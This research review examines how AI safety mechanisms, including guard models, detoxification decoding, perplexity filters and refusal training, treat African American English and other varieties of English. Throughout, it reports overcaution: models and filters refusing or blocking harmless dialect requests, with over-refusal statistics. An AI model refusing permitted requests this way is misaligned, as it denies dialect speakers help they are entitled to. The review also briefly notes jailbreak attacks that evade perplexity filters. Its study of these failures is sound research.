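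Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. They did not compare dialects of English, but one of their findings should still influence how researchers test dialects. A detector that recognises little in a language may also flag little, so a report that covers only false alarms can make a system seem fairest to the language it handles worst.

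*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested how a related kind of classifier, which identifies emotions in text, handles AAE. One classifier, SpanEmo, had a false-positive rate of 25% on texts with few AAE features and 60% on texts with many. In AAE texts, the best-performing models falsely detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often. Törnberg's results suggest that chat models make a similar mistake. Anger is not a safety violation, but a moderation system that relied on such judgements would treat ordinary AAE as hostile.

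### Disinformation in 50 dialects

DIA-HARM, the benchmark by Lucas and colleagues, covers the most dialects. The team took news stories, health claims and social media posts from nine existing collections, already labelled true or false, and used Multi-VALUE to convert them into 50 varieties of English. This produced about 195,000 texts, which they used to test 16 detectors. Changing the grammar of a claim doesn't change whether it is true, so if a detector's label changes, the detector must be responding at least partly to style.

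Ten of the detectors were trained for the task. When trained only on SAE, nine of them lost 1.4 to 3.6 F1 points on dialect versions of human-written texts. The tenth, CT-BERT, gained 11.4 points, probably because its earlier training on tweets about Covid-19 suited it poorly to the SAE articles. On AI-generated texts, detection stayed the same or improved slightly. Lucas and colleagues think that detectors recognise these texts by traces of machine writing that survive the conversion to dialect.

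Small average losses hid errors in both directions. On human-written texts, detectors trained on SAE missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. When detectors were trained on dialect text instead, the main error in 43 dialects became flagging true statements as false, and the false-positive rate was 4.7 points higher than in the SAE baseline. When they were trained on both, all 50 dialects had this problem and the false-positive rate rose by an average of 11.3 points, though one older detector, dEFEND, accounted for much of that rise. A developer could therefore improve a detector's F1 score and still make it flag more of dialect speakers' true statements as false.

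Lucas and colleagues examined 31,189 errors that appeared only after texts were converted to dialect. In 27,020 of them, the detector flagged a true statement as false. Raising the threshold for flagging a text would not solve this, because the detector was more than 95% confident in 81.4% of these false alarms. Tweets made up a third of the test data but 71.7% of the false alarms, so short, informal posts seem to be at particular risk.

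The other six detectors, all general-purpose language models, did far worse than the trained ones, but some of their figures conflict. The paper reports that Mistral 7B had the best dialect score of the six, an F1 of 78.3, but also that it missed 99.3% of disinformation in dialect. These figures can't both describe the same test, because Lucas and colleagues average F1 over true and false texts, and a detector that missed nearly all the false ones could score at most about 51.

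The quality of the converted text is a larger concern. The team checked whether the dialect features in each text were ones that linguists have recorded for that variety. On this measure, human-written texts averaged only 0.20 and AI-generated texts 0.10. One conversion turned "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are". Either the program often produced features that don't belong to the dialect, or the automatic check failed to recognise genuine ones. Either problem would make the results for individual dialects unreliable.

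Lucas and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because natural dialect also differs from SAE in vocabulary and tone. That follows only if the conversions were accurate, since errors in the converted text could make the loss look bigger than it would be for real speakers. The team found no existing collection of disinformation that people wrote in non-standard dialects, so nobody can yet check which effect is larger.

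Disinformation detectors classify statements as true or false, while guard models have to detect threats, abuse and requests for help with crimes. The detectors' loss of 1 to 4 points on news and health claims is therefore a poor predictor of how often a guard model would block a harmless question in AAE or miss a dangerous one.

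## What happens when safety is enforced during text generation?

Rules that steer a model's word choice away from toxic text can also steer it away from harmless dialect. The main evidence comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which found that four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic also made it worse at continuing text in African American English (AAE). Three of the four were decoding constraints, which leave the model's parameters unchanged. Newer constraints exist, but published tests of them on English dialects are hard to find.

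### Blocklists and filtered drafts

The simplest constraint is a word blocklist, which sets the probability of any listed word to zero before the model picks the next word. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested this on GPT-2 with a list of profanity and slurs. It also tested a softer method, vocabulary shifting, which learns how strongly each word is associated with toxic text and makes the less toxic words more likely. Both methods treat a word the same way in every context, as *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) points out, so a blocklist blocks a listed word in a quotation or a joke between friends as well as in an insult.

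Blocking words can also make the text less fluent, because the model must use a less likely word instead. When *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) added a blocklist to another decoding method, the toxicity score fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but at one setting the perplexity of the output rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

A second approach is to let the model write several drafts, score each with a toxicity classifier and return the least toxic. Even a slight classifier bias against AAE can then remove nearly all AAE from the replies. Suppose half of a model's drafts are in AAE and half in SAE, all are harmless, and the classifier always scores the AAE drafts as slightly more toxic. With ten drafts, the user sees AAE only if all ten are in AAE, which happens about once in 1,000 replies (0.5¹⁰).

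### The guidance rule

Guidance methods adjust the probabilities of all the candidate words at each step. Many of them follow some version of this rule:

P_new(w) ∝ P_model(w) × P(non-toxic | text so far, w)^a

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The exponent a sets the strength of the constraint, and a = 0 leaves the model unchanged. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses Bayes' theorem to derive the rule for a = 1, which gives the probability of a word given that the finished text will have the desired property. Values of a above 1 give the constraint more weight than the theorem justifies.

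Suppose a model is completing "I'm ___ call my landlord", and its options are "going to", "gonna" and "finna", an AAE word that means "about to". The probabilities and scores in this example are invented.

| Wording | Model's probability | Non-toxic score | New probability, a = 1 | New probability, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| going to | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| gonna | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
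| finna | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

At a = 1, the three products are 0.475, 0.16 and 0.15, which add up to 0.785, so "finna" has a probability of 0.15 / 0.785 ≈ 0.19. At a = 4, its probability is close to zero, although the sentence is harmless with any of the three wordings.

The classifier may give "finna" a score of 0.50 because it has learned to associate the word with abuse, or because the word was too rare in its training data for a confident score. The rule treats both cases the same way, so a word can lose probability just for being unfamiliar.

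The bias also grows exponentially with the strength. The new probability of "going to" divided by that of "finna" is

(0.50 / 0.30) × (0.95 / 0.50)^a ≈ 1.67 × 1.9^a

This ratio is 1.7 without the constraint, 3.2 at a = 1 and 21.7 at a = 4. A developer who raises the strength to remove more insults therefore also removes more dialect, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Yang and Klein used the rule to make translations more formal. In their illustration, the model chooses "prefer" where it might otherwise have chosen "want". A toxicity classifier that rates informal words as more toxic would have the same effect, even if no one intended it.

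### PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

The best-known guidance methods differ in where the toxicity signal comes from and what it changes.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which changes the model's internal state instead of multiplying probabilities directly. A small classifier uses that state to estimate how likely the text is to have the unwanted property. The program calculates how to adjust the state to lower that estimate, makes a small adjustment, and usually repeats this 3 to 10 times before the model chooses a word. To keep the text fluent, it also limits how far the new probabilities can move from the original ones.

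All this is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured about 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM, compared with 0.06 seconds for the same model without a constraint and 0.095 seconds for their own method. GeDi uses a smaller language model that can predict the next word under either of two labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". If both labels are equally likely to begin with, the score for a text x is

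P(non-toxic | x) = P(x | non-toxic) / ( P(x | non-toxic) + P(x | toxic) )

The small model runs only once under each label to score every possible next word. GeDi then applies the guidance rule with a strength above 1 and removes some of the lowest-scoring words.

DExperts uses two extra models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine them with the main model as follows:

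P_new(w) ∝ P_model(w) × ( P_expert(w) / P_anti-expert(w) )^a

A word keeps its weight if the expert and anti-expert give it the same probability. If the anti-expert gives it twice the probability that the expert does, its weight falls to a quarter at a = 2, the strength used in the detoxification tests. "Finna" could lose probability this way if annotators had wrongly labelled many harmless AAE comments as toxic.

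Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Large, using harmless prompts. The table shows how often Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic, and the continuations' perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
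| DExperts, large extra models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts removed the most toxicity with a modest loss of measured fluency, though human raters found its text as fluent as GPT-2's. But harm to dialect would not show up in either the toxicity or the fluency score. Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of AAE, and language models assign AAE lower probability than SAE. A constraint that replaced harmless AAE with SAE could therefore improve both scores.

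### What the constraints did to AAE

Xu and colleagues measured that harm directly. They applied PPLM, GeDi and draft filtering to GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 345 million parameters. They also tested domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which fine-tunes the model on non-toxic text rather than constraining decoding. All four methods used training data from the same collection of online comments, which people had labelled for toxicity.

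The first test measured how well each modified model predicted non-toxic tweets. Some were in AAE, and others were versions of the same tweets in "White-Aligned English", the paper's term for its comparison variety. Another 1,000 tweets contained words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the identity tweets. The 4.3 figure does not measure the effect of dialect, because the identity tweets were chosen for their vocabulary and covered different subjects.

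Perplexity on the AAE tweets also rose disproportionately. The paper charts this for each method but gives approximate figures only for GeDi at different strengths. Without a constraint, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the White-Aligned versions. As the team increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. The constraint accounts for that increase, but the original threefold gap came from pretraining.

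A ratio of 400 may overstate the practical effect, because a few words with probabilities close to zero can raise perplexity enormously. The team set GeDi's strength to 0.3 for its main comparison because the default of 30 made perplexities nearly infinite. In the worked example, setting a = 30 would give "finna" a probability of about 3 in a billion.

The second test, which is closer to what a user would notice, prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 White-Aligned ones. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2, without being told which was which. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also tended to lower the quality of the continuations, with a larger drop after AAE prompts. Quality fell most in how well the continuations stayed on topic. On that measure, raters preferred GeDi's continuations only half as often after AAE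 prompts as after White-Aligned ones.

Comparing each method with unmodified GPT-2 helps separate the method's effect from the model's existing trouble with AAE. GPT-2 had not been through alignment, so safety tuning can't explain the results. But 50 prompts per variety is a small sample, and the paper doesn't report that the raters spoke AAE, which matters for judgements of style and fluency. Some of the lost quality in both varieties probably arose because the methods were trained on website comments but used to continue tweets.

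DAPT caused a similar bias without changing anything during generation, which supports Xu and colleagues' view that the main cause is toxicity data in which AAE is too often labelled toxic. A better decoding formula would not correct those labels.

### What perplexity leaves out

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar bias in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but their dialect results come from filtering the training data. Trained on the unfiltered data, the model had a loss of 5.53 nats per token on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-Aligned ones. When the team removed pages with high Perspective API scores and retrained it, loss rose more on AAE tweets than on White-Aligned ones.

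Draft filtering, with up to four drafts per prompt, reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation at least once in 25 attempts from 44% to 5%. On Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnicities, loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 nats for every group, so the filter seems to have been fair.

Welbl and colleagues explain why it doesn't. Suppose a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can then reduce the probability of a text to no less than ε times its original value. Spread over a text of n tokens, the increase in loss per token is at most

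−(1/n) × ln ε

If a filter rejected 99% of AAE replies, each 100 tokens long, ε would be 0.01 and the loss on those replies would rise by no more than 0.046 nats per token. That is small compared with Yang's tests, where the loss on AAE was already 0.56 nats higher than on SAE, yet users would hardly ever see a reply in AAE. So although a large rise in perplexity is evidence of bias, a small one doesn't show that the filter is fair. Xu and colleagues left draft filtering out of their perplexity test for a related reason, since it acts only after the model has finished writing, but their raters still noticed its effect on AAE prompts.

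Automatic toxicity scores can also exaggerate differences between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of AAE prompts and 59% of White-Aligned ones. People who rated 100 continuations in each variety gave average toxicity scores of 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for White-Aligned, out of 1. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but only the automatic one showed a clear dialect gap. A developer who relied on it might strengthen the constraint for AAE prompts unnecessarily.

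Perplexity measures how likely a model is to write a text, not how well it answers someone who writes that way. GeDi and DExperts change the probabilities of the words in the reply, but the main model still processes the question normally. A chatbot using either method might almost never write "finna" and still give good advice in Standard American English to a person who uses the word. PPLM could harm comprehension more, because it alters the model's stored representation of the earlier text.

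Xu and colleagues argue that detoxified models also struggle to understand AAE, and there is some evidence for this in their human evaluation, where the models strayed from the topic. But the task was to continue a tweet, and the natural continuation of an AAE tweet is more AAE. A model that had to avoid AAE might drift off topic for that reason alone. Chatbots mostly reply in SAE anyway, so the same constraint might affect their answers less.

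A model's uncertainty while reading a dialect prompt may be a poor guide to what happens in its answer. Yang measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, while the model read ReDial problems and when it answered. In 93% of pairs, the models were more uncertain while reading the AAE version. Having the models read one character at a time changed the dialect gap in uncertainty, but the changes during reading were unrelated to those at the answer, with a correlation of 0.001 over 13,197 pairs.

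A better test would judge the replies themselves. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 six-turn extracts from recorded AAE conversations and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini for the next turn. They then assessed whether it suited the conversation. Researchers could run the same test with and without a decoding constraint.

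### Newer constraints

Early constraints targeted toxic words, while many newer ones try to make a model refuse harmful requests. *SafeDecoding* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model to be safer, then moves the main model's probabilities towards the copy's for the first few words of a reply. Whether a model refuses depends largely on those words, as the tests by Qi and colleagues showed. In an attack called PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting a request. SafeDecoding cut PAIR's success rate on the chat model Vicuna from 88% to 4%.

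Fine-tuning a large model is expensive, so Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, used a small safety-trained model to guide a larger one. Simply mixing the two made the larger model much worse at school maths problems at high strength and added too little safety at low strength. The final method therefore changes its strategy according to how well the two models agree. The small model suggests the next few tokens, and the program counts how many pass a check against the combined probabilities of both models. If many pass, the program treats the request as ordinary and relies more on the large model, but if few pass, it treats the request as risky and relies more on the small one.

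With this design, the two models might disagree about a harmless AAE request only because the small one handles it less well, and the method could then switch to its cautious setting. The experiments that motivated the design used maths problems and harmful requests, so they can't show whether this happens. A test would need only harmless parallel prompts and a record of how often the setting changed in each variety. *SafeSpec* (2026) also builds safety checks into generation, using a small and a large model.

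Other methods use a reward model to guide the choice of each word, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. The reward model's errors then directly affect the reply, whereas in ordinary training its bias may or may not reach the chat model. For example, if a program multiplies each option's probability by e^r, where r is the reward, an AAE wording that scores 0.5 too low loses 39% (1 − e^−0.5) of its weight relative to the alternatives.

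Streaming guards are harm detectors that check a reply while the model is still writing it. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels the user's prompt, then classifies every token of the reply as safe, unsafe or possibly controversial, so the system can stop the reply midway. Evaluations of such guards usually count a reply as unsafe if any one of these checks raises an alarm, according to *NExT-Guard* (2026), so small error rates can add up. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a guard would stop about 2% of 200-token replies. At 0.05% per token, it would stop about 9.5%.

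These guards also have to classify text before the sentence is complete. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this as the reason they tend to block sensitive but harmless content. In "We be killing it every show", a guard processes "killing" before the words that make it a boast. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for complete sentences instead, and *PGuard* (2026) can send flagged text to a slower model to be rechecked. Either change might reduce false alarms in dialect, but only if the guard or the second model can interpret the dialect correctly.

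*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested a decoding method on AAE, but to reduce dialect bias rather than to enforce safety. It found that six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred SAE continuations even after AAE text. The study tried several remedies, including context-aware decoding, which favours words that fit the preceding text. Shifting the models' internal states worked best, improving the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the next best remedy.

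### Perplexity filters on prompts

A perplexity filter blocks a prompt before generation starts if its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model, is too high. Developers designed it to stop attacks that add a string of near-random words to a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the limit at the highest perplexity in a standard collection of harmful requests without such strings. The filter caught every prompt the attack program generated, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions.

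Dialect would probably raise the share of requests that a perplexity filter blocks. In Yang's tests, AAE problems had about 1.75 times the perplexity of their SAE versions. At that ratio, a filter that blocks prompts with a perplexity above 30 would pass an SAE request with a perplexity between 17 and 30 but block the same request in AAE. Misspellings that replaced 5% of characters raised perplexity by a factor of 1.36, enough to block a request that had scored above 22 with correct spelling.

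Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a perplexity filter can raise false alarms on code, web addresses, mathematics and any other text with naturally high perplexity. Dialect fits that description, but the warning is not based on a dialect test. The report also found that the filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector raised no alarm at any of five thresholds over 3,000 trials with fluent attack prompts, and 346 of the attacks succeeded.

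The filter can therefore miss a harmful request written in fluent standard English and may block a harmless question in AAE. It might also stop some harmful requests in dialect, which would make a system look safer in AAE for reasons unrelated to what the requests mean. A much higher threshold would let most dialect users through and still catch strings of random words. Developers could choose the threshold by running harmless AAE, Singlish and misspelled prompts through the filter without generating replies.

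## What makes safety behaviour steadier across varieties of English?

The best-supported remedy is to include both harmless and harmful requests in the variety of English concerned in safety training, but the evidence comes from a single study of Singlish. Training models to explain refusals without a stock apology also reduces over-refusal, though the tests were in SAE. None of the studies below compared refusals of the same requests in SAE and dialect before and after the remedy, so none shows that the dialect gap in refusals shrank.

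| Remedy | What researchers tested | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect examples in safety training | Refusals in Singlish | Over-refusal if harmless examples are missing |
| Explanations instead of stock refusals | Refusals in SAE | Slightly more harmful compliance |
| Training shared safety pathways | Harmful compliance in several languages | Needs access to the model's parameters |
| Steering the model's internal state | Preference for AAE or SAE wording, and sentiment labels | Less fluent SAE in some models |
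| Converting dialect to SAE | Meaning, tone and task performance | Lost meaning |

### Harmful and harmless requests in dialect

Suppose a safety dataset has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests in SAE. Its developer finds that the model complies with harmful requests in AAE, so they add 200 harmful and 50 harmless AAE requests. AAE now accounts for 16.7% of the harmful requests (200/1,200) but 4.8% of the harmless ones (50/1,050), so its share is 3.5 times as large among the harmful requests.

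A model that learned this pattern would multiply the odds that a prompt is harmful by 3.5 whenever the prompt was in AAE. If the question about killing ants had a 20% probability of being harmful in SAE, it would have a 47% probability in AAE (the odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.875). With no harmless AAE examples, the data would set no limit on the ratio. With 200 of each kind, the ratio would be 1, and dialect would not help predict harm.

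Lim and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO on unsafe prompts alone wrongly refused 69.4% of safe Singlish prompts. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced this to 24.0%, but the rate was only 1.0% when they used KTO with both safe and unsafe prompts. They point out that when every training prompt is unsafe, refusing always improves the training score, so the model may have learned to refuse more prompts of every kind.

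The successful version lost little general ability, with benchmark scores about 2.9% lower on average. Its effect on toxicity is less clear. The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction, but the share of unsafe prompts that drew a toxic reply fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. This version also refused 99.6% of those prompts, so the automatic classifiers must have labelled at least 8.3% of its replies as both refusals and toxic. This may be because some refusals repeated offensive words from the prompt.

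Equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests are not enough if the two sets cover different subjects. *AfriGuard* uses a better design, in which a language model, Grok 3, generated two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, so that the setting stayed the same while the intent changed. Native speakers labelled every prompt. Fine-tuning on the dataset substantially improved safety in the study's African languages, as measured on scenarios that were not in the training data. A dialect version could put all four prompts in both SAE and AAE, with labels from annotators who know which dialect they are reading.

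Adding dialect to training data can reduce accuracy in Standard American English, according to the review of earlier work in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. The disinformation detectors in DIA-HARM also raised more false alarms after training on dialect text.

### Explanations in place of stock refusals

The form of the answers used in safety training also matters. Most refusals in safety datasets combine a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of the danger. *Refuse without Refusal* tested whether the stock sentence teaches models to react to alarming words.

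The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same but varied the replies, which gave an explanation with or without the stock sentence. In another version, the explanation named the dangerous act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of only mentioning "this kind of behavior". The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models answered, with results for two benchmarks in each cell.

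| Model and training reply | Harmful requests answered | Harmless, alarming-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stock sentence and explanation | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation naming the act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |
| Mistral 7B, stock sentence and explanation | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| Mistral 7B, explanation only | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
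| Mistral 7B, explanation naming the act | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |

Removing the stock sentence led both models to help with many more harmless requests, but also to give a few more harmful answers. On four tests with harmful requests designed to get around safety training, the models complied about as often on average with or without the sentence. General ability showed no consistent change, although Llama scored almost 6 points lower on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, without the sentence.

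The apology is only part of the problem. When the researchers began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered just 44% of the harmless requests on one test and 46% on the other. Using 15 different refusal sentences raised this to 55% on both tests, still below the results for explanations alone. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for a model to connect a few surface words to a whole type of reply.

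A further experiment suggests how dialect could become one of those cues. The researchers added the stock sentence only to replies whose requests contained a particular word, such as "shoot". Llama then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%. For "kill", the drop was 6 points, or three of the 50 test requests. If most of the AAE requests in a dataset were answered with stock refusals, a model might similarly start to refuse more harmless requests containing habitual "be".

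The main comparisons did not include dialect, so this remains a prediction. A test of it should not be scored by searching replies for a list of refusal phrases, because a model trained on explanations may refuse to say how to blow up a house by replying that doing so is illegal and dangerous, which the list could miss.

### Training the pathways that languages share

Safety training might also carry over better if it focused on the parts of a model that already produce refusals in several languages. Miao and colleagues looked for neurons, the units in a model's layers, that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers that tended to activate together or affected each other, then kept the links that English shared with another language.

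To check whether these pathways mattered, the team replaced their activity with its average for harmless requests. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B then complied with 53% of harmful requests in other languages, up from 31%, while disrupting an equal number of random pathways had almost no effect. The team then trained only the pathways, which contain less than 1% of the model's parameters. On a second test, Gemma 2 9B's average harmful compliance across five languages, including English, fell from 12.3% to 2.3%, compared with 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

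These scores cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure over-refusal. AAE and SAE probably share more of these pathways than English and Bengali do, which could make the method easier to apply or leave less for it to improve.

### Do models silently correct AAE?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six aligned models on real AAE tweets. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE, which produced 17,479 sets of three texts. The researchers split each tweet and its SAE translation into a beginning and an ending, then measured whether a model preferred the SAE or AAE ending after each beginning.

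The SAE ending was more predictable to every model, even after an AAE beginning. But when asked to choose the better ending after an AAE beginning, only four of the six models chose the SAE ending more often than the AAE one. Phi-3 chose the SAE ending 70% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose it 37% of the time.

The choice test also depended on where the researchers split the sentence. Phi-4 chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 40% of the time in the main test, but 60% when the split was at the midpoint. The paper attributes this to missing or repeated words where the SAE and AAE halves met, and relies instead on a score based on probabilities:

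score = log P(S | s) + log P(S | a) − log P(A | s) − log P(A | a)

Here S and A are the SAE and AAE endings, and s and a are the corresponding beginnings. The score was positive for all six models, regardless of where the beginning was split from the ending. But it measures how much more probable SAE endings are overall, so a model could adapt well to AAE beginnings and still have a positive score. Gemma had the highest score, although it usually chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning. Part of the score is probably the familiar gap in how well models predict the two varieties.

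In every model, the preference for SAE was strongest for sentences with features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody". Spelling may also have contributed. In one of the paper's examples, the AAE ending is "it Would Hang Upp", and the SAE version corrects the spelling and capitals as well as the wording.

Dialect also affected how the models labelled a tweet's sentiment. To reduce the effect of translation errors, the researchers kept only tweets whose original and back-translated AAE versions received the same label. Among these tweets, Gemma still labelled the SAE version differently in 13% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 48%. The study tested six aligned models and no base models, so it can't show whether alignment caused any of these preferences.

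### Steering models towards AAE

In the same study, the researchers then tried to reduce the models' preference for SAE without retraining them. They ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE beginnings through each model, subtracted the SAE internal state from the AAE one, and averaged the differences. This gave a "dialect direction", v, for each layer.

Next, they looked for the layers that mattered most. They added random noise to the AAE words in 1,200 sentences, then restored the original state one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the preference for AAE endings. They chose the four layers with the largest effect and changed the internal state, h, in each:

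h′ = h + β × w × v

The weight w is larger for layers that had more effect, and β sets the overall strength. The adjustment is applied to every token, so the system doesn't need to identify the user's dialect. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning, and how much steering increased perplexity on SAE. LoRA, the comparison method, is a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute.

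| Model | Unmodified | LoRA | Steered | Increase in SAE perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39% | 45% | 58% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 33% | 43% | 57% | 19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 30% | 42% | 50% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 44% | 51% | 66% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 52% | 61% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 54% | 65% | 1.3% |

Steering worked better than LoRA in all six models, and the rate at which they chose SAE endings after SAE beginnings changed by less than 3 points. These gains are more reliable than the starting figures because every method was tested on the same items. Unmodified Gemma chose AAE 63% of the time in the audit but 43% in this test. The two tests used different sets of tweets, but the paper doesn't explain why the gap is so large.

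Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared continuations for 200 tweets without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered version a better dialect match 73% of the time and the unmodified version 10%. They found exaggerated AAE in 5% of the steered continuations and 35% of the unmodified ones.

Too much steering worsened performance on SAE. At the highest strength, Phi-4's perplexity on SAE rose from 26.5 to 45.2. At the chosen strengths, scores on general knowledge and school maths changed by no more than 2.5 points, within the margin of error.

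The effect of steering on safety is unknown because the researchers did not test refusals. They also left posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms out of the human comparison, because models often refuse or rewrite them. Refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's internal state, so moving that state towards African American English could make refusals more or less likely. Researchers could measure this by running parallel harmful and harmless requests with steering on and off.

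### Converting dialect into standard English

A developer could instead have a program rewrite each message in SAE before the chatbot reads it. The chatbot would then receive wording closer to its safety examples and would not need retraining. Klisura and colleagues built such a system in 2025 for questions about privacy policies, but they tested task performance, not refusals. The system requires additional models, and any mistake in the rewriting reaches the chatbot.

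In 2023, Deas and colleagues found that models often lost meaning when converting African American English (AAE) to Standard American English (SAE). One model left "he faded" unchanged, although it meant he was high. GPT-4 turned "It used to be broken controllers", which means there used to be broken controllers, into a statement that controllers would break. AAE speakers generally judged that models preserved meaning and tone less well in this direction than when converting SAE to AAE, even in texts without offensive words.

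Such mistakes could affect safety. If someone asks what to do because a friend is "faded" and won't wake up, a chatbot given the wrong meaning may miss a possible overdose. The models also removed more offensive words when converting to SAE. This could prevent false alarms over harmless slang, but it could also make a real threat look milder.

Newer models probably convert AAE better, but recent evidence is limited. In the silent-correction study, Gemini failed to produce a usable translation for only 16 of 17,495 tweets, ten of them because its safety filter blocked the text. Three AAE speakers checked whether 2,000 translations preserved the original meaning and gave the same answer for 91.3% of them. That figure measures their agreement, not the share of accurate translations.

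An automatic classifier rated 25% of the SAE translations as positive, compared with 19% of the AAE originals. Either the translations softened the tone or the classifier misclassified some of the AAE messages. A safer design would give the chatbot both the original message and the SAE translation, so it could use the original to catch translation mistakes.

Telling a chatbot to answer in SAE doesn't solve the comprehension problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed their models to explain every answer in SAE, and accuracy was still lower for questions in AAE.

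### Do speakers want replies in AAE?

Speakers who object to having their words corrected may not want a chatbot to imitate them either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a 2025 study of AI writing tools by Basoah and colleagues, in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. It also cites *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) as evidence that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE. Finch and colleagues found that AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used AAE.

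These findings can all be true. A writing tool that changes "ain't" to "isn't" alters the user's voice, while a chatbot that replies in SAE does not. How well a model imitates AAE also matters, since speakers might reject an exaggerated version but accept a natural one. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) studied how people respond to models that use minority groups' ways of speaking. It gave the model tweets and transcripts of interviews with AAE speakers from Atlanta and Washington as examples.

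Replying in Standard American English by default and switching to African American English on request would let users choose, as they wish to. Neither setting would make the chatbot safer by itself, because the chatbot would still have to interpret the user's message correctly and identify whether the request is harmful.

### Reporting results by variety

An overall score can hide a large dialect gap. Suppose 5% of the harmless prompts in a test are in AAE and the rest are in SAE, and a model refuses 10% of the AAE prompts but only 2% of the SAE prompts. Its overall refusal rate is 2.4%, close to the 2% for SAE.

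The research on these remedies doesn't show whether major developers' 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with new models, break down refusal rates by variety of English. A useful report would name each variety instead of giving a single figure for "English", explain who wrote the prompts, and give separate results for harmful and harmless requests in both SAE and dialect.

A safety evaluation should also measure how often the model's answers help. When Lemofouet and colleagues tested the original model in Hausa, it refused every harmful prompt but was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless ones.

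*AfriGuard* shows that this kind of reporting is practical. It has about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages and compares the results with those for the English versions. Developers could do the same for AAE, Singlish and other varieties. They could also run the comparison that isolates the effect of safety tuning, which outside researchers can't run on a closed model.
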